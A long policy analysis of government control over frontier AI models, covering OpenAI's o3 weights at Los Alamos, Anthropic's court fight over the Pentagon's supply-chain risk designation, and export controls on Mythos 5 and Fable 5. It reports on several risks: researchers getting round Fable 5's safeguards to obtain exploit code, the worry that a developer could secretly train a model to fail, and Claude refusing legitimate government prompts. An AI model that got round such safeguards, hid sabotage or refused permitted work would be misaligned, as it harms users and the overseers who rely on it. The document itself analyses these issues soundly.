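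The laboratory also has to watch for misuse. In some ways it is better at this than OpenAI, because its experts can tell suspicious nuclear questions from routine ones. It also knows who its users are, whereas OpenAI's public service is open to strangers. But the laboratory has an interest in its own research. If someone there used the model in a way that was lawful but broke OpenAI's terms, only people who wanted the work done could notice. An outside developer reading the logs would at least have a different interest.

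Withdrawing the model depends on the same people. If OpenAI decided that o3 was unsafe, or no longer wanted its models used on warheads, it could refuse to supply a replacement. But it could not switch off the copy already at Los Alamos unless the weights need an expiring key.

OpenAI has argued that this kind of control matters. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that when OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, it limited deployment to the cloud. The company retained "full discretion" over its safeguards, could run and update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and kept cleared staff involved. It said these arrangements made its bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions "more enforceable" than the terms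 of earlier agreements.

By the same reasoning, any bans that OpenAI set at Los Alamos are harder to enforce. OpenAI could reply that laboratory scientists who simulate warheads are a smaller and more predictable group than the armed forces, and have few occasions to conduct surveillance or steer a drone. That seems a fair reason to accept weaker control at a laboratory, but only if the model stays with those scientists. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the two sides disputed whether a developer can still alter a model after the military has deployed it.

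Putting the weights at Los Alamos also creates a second copy to guard. The laboratory is used to protecting secrets, and its physical security is probably better than most technology companies'. The more likely danger is a trusted employee with access to the files. Users at three laboratories add little to this risk as long as they can only send questions to the model, but each administrator who can access the files adds substantially to it.

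The theft risk falls as the model ages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a thief would gain much less from o3 now than in May 2025. The laboratory's benefit from the model shrinks for the same reason. If it keeps the old model, its scientists fall behind colleagues elsewhere who use a hosted service. Getting the newest version each time would require another delivery and give the laboratory new weights to guard.

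### What the laboratory gains

The main advantage of running o3 on a classified network is that scientists can give it secret weapons data without the data leaving the network. Otherwise, they would first have to remove everything secret from a problem, which might leave little of a question about how a particular component ages. In May 2024, Sandia became the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give its staff an AI chat tool, but they could use it only for sensitive unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025).

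OpenAI also cannot cut off the service in a commercial or political dispute. That protection became more valuable as scientists grew to rely on the model. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how fast people came to depend on it.

However, holding model weights does not prevent the government from restricting a laboratory's use of them. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the White House had restricted the NSA's use of Anthropic's model. The White House could give a national laboratory a similar order about weights in its own machine room. The decision to move Venado had a similar effect on the scientists whose projects it ended, even though the government owned the computer throughout.

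Another advantage of a local copy is that it changes only when the laboratory changes it. A developer may alter a hosted model at any time, so a researcher who repeats last month's analysis may get a different answer. Being able to rerun exactly the same model helps scientists at a weapons laboratory, who have to defend their conclusions about warheads they cannot test. However, the model's faults also remain until the laboratory updates it.

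### What OpenAI received

No price has come to light. The deal may have involved money, but the benefits visible in public are political and scientific.

OpenAI announced the deal in Washington ten days after President Trump's inauguration, at a meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new administration. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, the company presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the administration. It was also due to preview unreleased products for government officials at the meeting, which it had not done before. Other technology companies were then courting the White House with large donations to the inauguration. Running its model on a supercomputer for the nuclear laboratories presumably earned OpenAI at least as much goodwill.

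The scientific benefits began before the weights arrived. In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI planned an experiment on whether GPT-4o, which handles images and speech as well as text, helps people carry out biological laboratory work. Earlier studies had tested people on written tasks, but in this one experts would perform and troubleshoot a safe procedure, standing in for a dangerous one, so that the researchers could measure how much the model improved the experts' results. OpenAI needs such measurements to judge whether its models could help someone make a weapon, and it has no comparable biology laboratories. Los Alamos also helped assess how well o1 reasoned.

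OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentions another benefit OpenAI gets in return, "structured feedback" from government scientists. This came from the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, an event at nine laboratories where more than 1,000 researchers tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and assessed the answers. OpenAI does not connect the feedback with Venado, which is probably a poor source of it because it is on a classified network. OpenAI would learn a great deal from seeing where o3 fails on weapons physics, but its cleared researchers could not simply take the examples back to train a commercial model.

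The same December 2025 announcement describes a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the Energy Department. The memorandum provides for exchanging technical expertise and leaves particular projects to later agreements, so it did not itself transfer any more weights. It is part of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up research with AI. OpenAI hopes to use the department's facilities and data, for example in fusion energy. If the work at Los Alamos helped win that access, it may have been worth more to the company than a licence fee.

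### The next machines and the move to the cloud

Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. One is meant for weapons research and the other for less secret science, which should give the researchers who lost access to Venado another machine to use. The choice of hardware does not determine which developers' models will run on it.

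The NNSA has also prepared an alternative to keeping weights on a laboratory's own computer. On 30 June it opened a cloud with Amazon Web Services for secret information and "restricted data", the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design (NNSA, 2026). It is the agency's first cloud authorised for such material, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said that the government could no longer set the pace in AI or wait five to seven years to buy equipment, and that agencies use cloud services because these keep up with industry. He was speaking at Amazon's own conference, but the ageing copy of o3 supports his point.

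A classified cloud could make updates easier while keeping the data off the public internet, but it would add a third party. The cloud company might operate the computers, the government would control access to the network, and the developer could do only what the other two allowed. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with eight technology companies also leave open who holds the weights.

The three laboratories have also begun to train a model of their own. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who leads the project, says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models often answer the NNSA's questions poorly because nobody could train them on its secret data. Each laboratory trains a copy of the shared model on its own records, which never leave that laboratory. Software then averages the three sets of updated weights and sends the result back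 for another round of training. By January 2026 the team had a working prototype, and the laboratories had signed a memorandum on how to transfer the weights.

In principle they could retrain o3 in the same way, but they would need OpenAI's permission and full access to its files. Weights trained on weapons data would probably be secret, so OpenAI could not take them back or inspect them freely. Their own model avoids these problems, though it may be less capable in general than a commercial one.

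For less secret work, the laboratories can use models whose developers have published the weights. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) describes a service at Argonne, another Energy Department laboratory, that offers such models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its users include researchers at Los Alamos and Livermore. These weights don't have to be delivered by hand, and the developers gave up the power to withdraw them by releasing them publicly.

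No published government standard appears to cover how to guard a company's frontier weights on a classified system. RAND's security levels are a research proposal, and the SL5 specification is an outside group's draft. The laboratories have strict rules for classified information, but o3 was a commercial product when it arrived, and it is unclear from the public statements whether its weights became classified once they were on Venado. If they did not, Los Alamos's duty to protect them may come mainly from a contract that is not public.

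## Limits on military use: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

OpenAI has said little about how Los Alamos may use its model. Anthropic's limits on military use are public because the Pentagon told the company to remove them and the dispute went to court. The dispute raised the question of whether a developer that sells AI to the armed forces can keep any say in how they use it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed events and ruled for Anthropic on most points.

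### The contract and its two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic supplies these models through other companies' platforms. It obtained a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its Pentagon contract of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years.

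Anthropic gave military users more freedom than commercial ones. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

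Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Amodei supported the ban on autonomous fighting because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the harm a mistake might do. Anthropic supported the ban on surveillance because it believed that AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

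According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. An officer with minutes to act would probably have agreed with him.

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The dispute worsened because an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. The conservative outlet RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The evidence in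 Lin's court did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, but Michael still cited the incident as a reason for distrust.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

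### The ban and its reach

The next day, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for non-military work, such as a company that sold boots to the army using it to write advertisements.

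Agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury and the State Department ended their use of Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It told the court that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of working with the company.

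### Could Anthropic alter the model?

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. His main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company decided that someone had crossed one of its red lines.

The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted him. Anthropic hands each model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors and afterwards cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before they install it. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real uses and compare its answers with answers from earlier models and people. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores how risky each prompt looks, but Anthropic cannot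 read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

The government offered no evidence against this account and eventually told Lin that access to a deployed model was not its "true concern".

Anthropic's partners and the Pentagon controlled the computers running its models, so Anthropic had given up the monitoring and the power to withdraw access that usually come with hosted access. Its two bans were promises in a contract, and it would probably not have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

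The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly train its next model to fail at certain tasks, and that the Pentagon's tests might miss the problem. This is possible in principle, since testers can try only a limited number of prompts and a model may misbehave in a situation they didn't imagine. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In the government's view, Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, so it could have kept the old one while it investigated.

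### Evidence that Claude refused government work

Lin described a 2025 episode in which the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness.

The appeals court in Washington took refusals more seriously. It found that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

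The CDC episode is weak evidence about combat, because the agency was using a different model under a stricter policy. Government users also noticed those refusals and got them fixed, whereas the Pentagon worried about a refusal that nobody would discover until an operation was under way.

### Two laws with different wording

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth used two laws that each authorise such a designation. The laws define the risk differently, and challenges to designations under them go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

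| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed after a 2010 report on attacks through suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
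| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld (25 September 2026) |

Lin also heard the challenge to Trump's order and to Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, so she considered the government's whole campaign, while the Washington judges had to decide only whether one exclusion was lawful.

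### The San Francisco rulings

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 27 August she granted summary judgment, a ruling a court can make without a trial when no important facts are in dispute.

She held that § 3252 covers covert attacks such as malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she thought a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on them. The government had also skipped mandatory steps. The law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

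Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. The two bans had been in force for two years, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk. The threat of a designation came only after the dispute reached the press, and the measures came the day after Amodei's public statement. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press.

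The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was willing to sign a contract with Anthropic in private, it had publicly punished the company for its public stance. Michael's "very close" email is strong evidence for her view, though a negotiator might also send such a message to get better terms from a company under pressure.

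Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it notice and a chance to respond before it lost the ability to compete for federal work. She ruled against Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings because the government conceded that no law authorised it. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his powers. She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, so the department could still choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

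### The decision in Washington

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

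The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The outcome depended largely on how the court read the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited it to hostile acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse tasks therefore manipulates its design and operation. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

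The majority then found that the risk was serious enough. The key step in its reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage".

Lin had recorded as undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce its Pentagon restrictions by technical means. The two statements are partly about different times. Anthropic has no control over a model after delivery, but it can train refusals into the model beforehand, and they remain in the delivered copy. But training would be a poor way to enforce a ban on mass surveillance, because a model given a batch of phone records usually cannot tell whether they belong to a lawful investigation of one gang or a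 programme to watch a whole city.

On free speech, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. He also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to respond. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority excused the lack of earlier notice on grounds of urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

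Henderson thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor could "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She had hinted at this view in May, when she called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Krumins and Ligon (2026) write in their case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that she argued Anthropic met the statutory definition, but the passages MeriTalk quotes show she argued the opposite.

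Henderson seems right about how far the majority's definition reaches. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so they all "manipulate" their products in this sense. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling would also cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills. A defender of the ruling could answer that the secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would do. But the firm says the majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's challenge to that finding. If courts review such findings lightly, the broad definition leaves the secretary with few limits.

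The ruling could also discourage developers from training limits into their models, which is more dependable than writing them into contracts. A contractual restriction cannot make a weapon fail, so a developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's position has a reason to put its limits only in the contract. It would then rely on the customer to obey terms whose breach it could not detect. Even then, it might not avoid a dispute, because the Pentagon also objected to the contract terms.

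### How far the courts disagree

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. This is plausible as far as the statutes are concerned, because a company can "manipulate" a product without being an "adversary".

Both courts had to decide why Hegseth acted, so the wording of the statutes cannot explain their disagreement about speech. Katsas looked at one exclusion, which a failed negotiation could naturally explain, while Lin looked at that failure together with a presidential ban and a boycott that went far beyond the contract. But she also found that the § 3252 designation itself was retaliation, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the one Katsas upheld. It is hard to see how speech could have caused one designation but not the other when both came from the same quarrel.

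Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole, ETV Bharat reports, so civilian agencies can still buy Claude. Some contractors may have to identify and report where Anthropic's products appear in their government work, including in third-party tools.

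### Must a supplier accept every lawful use?

One premise of the Pentagon's case is that commanders need equipment that works when they use it. The appeals court's majority relied on this premise when it described models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The second premise is that accountable officials, acting within the law, should decide what the military does. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

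The third premise is that Anthropic's terms amounted to such a veto, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic could not stop a deployed model, and nothing suggests that it tried to stop the operation its executive had asked about. But it did propose that commanders phone the company to ask for exceptions. An officer who relied on Claude might also have worried that Anthropic would later allege a breach of contract or refuse to supply the next model.

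Even if all three premises are true, they support only a decision to buy from someone else. To justify keeping Claude out of contractors' defence work, the Pentagon must also assume that a product containing Claude carries the same risk as Claude itself. This is reasonable for a drone whose software depends on the model. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had never mentioned this point and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. None of this supports a ban on Claude at the Treasury or in a contractor's private business.

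Anthropic first argues that a developer knows the weaknesses of its own models. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave". Anthropic also argues that sellers may refuse to sell for a purpose they consider unsafe, as long as the buyer is free to go elsewhere. Anthropic had stated its limits from the beginning, so the Pentagon knew the terms when it adopted Claude.

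The claim that Claude is unreliable supports the weapons ban better than the surveillance ban. If Claude cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, a careful manufacturer would not sell it as the sole decision-maker in a weapon. The Pentagon could reply that it routinely tests weapons and can judge the risk itself. Models also improve, so a ban that depends on unreliability should end once they become reliable.

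Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is mostly about what governments ought to do. Amodei feared that AI could let officials do things to Americans that the law had never considered, and he would presumably fear it more if the AI worked perfectly. The case for leaving decisions to accountable officials is strongest here, because a private company has no special authority over the balance between security and privacy. But a promise to use the model lawfully also gives the least protection here, since Amodei's complaint was that the law permits too much.

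The case for letting a supplier refuse therefore depends largely on how easily the Pentagon can replace it. If several companies offer similar models, a refusal does little harm and the case is good. If one model is far ahead, or has become hard to remove, refusing to sell it begins to resemble a veto. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, which undermines his own claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto. But the government was eager to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model only weeks after the designations, which suggests that the other suppliers were less able to replace Anthropic than he implied.

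### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified Pentagon work within hours of the break with Anthropic. Outlook Business reported that OpenAI said it had kept restrictions much like those over which Anthropic lost its place with the Pentagon, and more technical control than Anthropic had.

| | Anthropic before the break | OpenAI, by its own account | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule |
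|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Banned | Allowed where lawful |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Directing the weapons banned | Allowed where lawful |
| Control after deployment | None | Runs and updates its own classifiers; cleared staff stay involved | Requires none for the developer |

The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's bans because they only restate what law and policy already forbid, which would make them compatible with "any lawful use". They would then offer no protection if the law changed or had never addressed the use in question. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because he had lost the business to OpenAI that day, gave a harsher explanation in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He called the reported safeguards "safety theater" and said that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for supporting regulation and not supporting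 Trump.

OpenAI's arrangement fits the appeals court's definition of risk at least as well as Anthropic's did. A company that can update the filters on a deployed military model has a more direct way to "manipulate" it than a company that cannot see the prompts. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, which suggests that its trust in the supplier mattered more than what the supplier could technically do to the model.

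If officials followed Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon's agreements on classified use with Google, xAI and six other companies contain the "any lawful use" term. Some of the companies' employees disagree with the policy. A group from OpenAI and Google, speaking only for themselves, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic.

A standard term is useful because every supplier faces the same rule and officers do not have to remember a different list of forbidden uses for each model. The term also leaves the limits to law and to the officials who interpret it, even when only the government's own lawyers know what a classified programme does. A developer that accepts the term can still warn the Pentagon that its model is bad at identifying targets, but can no longer insist that the Pentagon act on the warning.

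### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had extended a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, excused the secretary for bypassing the law's notice procedures, departed from the circuit's own decisions on due process and ignored evidence of retaliation. On the first point, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

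The due process complaint may be the one most likely to interest the other judges, because it concerns consistency within their own court. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company without first giving it a proper chance to respond. The judges in that case refused to assume that a response would have made no difference. A month later, the majority in Anthropic's case decided that earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The war may justify treating the cases differently. If it doesn't, the court gave more protection to a company the government regards as Chinese military than to an American supplier.

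Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request on 20 October. According to MeriTalk, they argued that no company could keep its commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

The government opposed the request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the ruling, whose definition could cover any supplier that builds limits into its product. The government could respond, though, that few suppliers will ever be in a dispute like this one.

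Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this request has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude was still in force when he wrote on 20 November.

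## An export licence for model access: the order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and within hours Americans could not use them either. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over how the armed forces could use Claude.

### Mythos Preview and the queue for access

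Officials had begun to object two months earlier, over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model in early April and, through Project Glasswing, let about 50 organisations use it to look for flaws in their own systems. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the first day, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model.

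Anthropic then planned to admit about 70 more companies, for a total of about 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan, partly because it feared misuse. Officials also worried that Anthropic had too few chips to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use. The NSA was already a user, so a water company that wanted Mythos to check its control systems would have been competing with the agency for the same chips.

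Officials also worried that Anthropic had already given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). These partners reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company. At this stage the White House had only stated its opposition and had not claimed any legal power over Anthropic's choice of customers.

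### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Someone who could get round all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about the problem, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national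 cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that, according to an official, the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic needed a licence to send Mythos 5 or Fable 5 out of the United States, to move either model between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a "foreign person" inside the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the country. A German engineer working in Ohio could therefore keep using Fable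 5 with a green card but not with a temporary work visa. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, including those who had helped to build the models.

Anthropic had to apply for individual licences through the Commerce Department's online portal and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The letter would stay in force until the department sent another.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, because a consumer's account does not show the person's nationality and a company's account does not show which employee is using it. It therefore closed both models to everyone and left its other models running. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, as Mondaq notes.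 That data might let it obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

Lutnick may have intended the rule about foreigners to take the model away from Americans as well. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, an aggregator's copy of a reporter's post, quotes Amodei as telling him, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick as answering, "That's the point." The post is weak evidence of his intent.

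### Three users under two letters

Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. His letter of 26 June exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reports that this allowed Anthropic to supply the model to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The order still applied to Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

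Consider a bank in Frankfurt, an American power company that employs some foreign engineers, and a French researcher who works at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

| User | After the letter of 12 June | After the letter of 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt bank | Licence needed for both models | Licence still needed for both, unless the bank is on the list |
| American staff of the power company | No licence needed | No licence needed |
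| Foreign engineers at the power company | Licence needed for both | If the company is on the list, none needed for Mythos 5; still needed for Fable 5 |
| French researcher at Anthropic | Licence needed for both | None needed for Mythos 5; still needed for Fable 5 |

The table shows only what the letters required. In practice, none of these people could use either model for the first two weeks, including the power company's American staff, whom the first letter allowed to use them. After 26 June they could use Mythos 5 again if their employer was on the list, but Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone.

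Read literally, the second letter also let the French researcher use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but still required a licence for Fable 5, which has more. This odd result makes more sense if the aim was to know who every user was than if it was to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners in general, because Anthropic and its listed partners are identifiable organisations, while Fable's users could be anyone.

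Her exemption was probably the easiest for the government to grant. Rozenshtein (2026) had warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

### What Anthropic gave to end the controls

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

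Anthropic also made broader promises. Before it releases a model that advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, send them its reports on malicious users before publication, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued work the company was already doing. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cites commitments to report security risks, disclose malicious activity and work with the government on how to release present and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep those commitments.

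In return, Anthropic received permission to sell to foreigners, which it had not needed three weeks earlier. The bargain heavily favours the government. A developer can leave its testing agreement with CAISI without penalty, but if Anthropic breaks its June promises, which are voluntary in form, Commerce can threaten to take its product off the market again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

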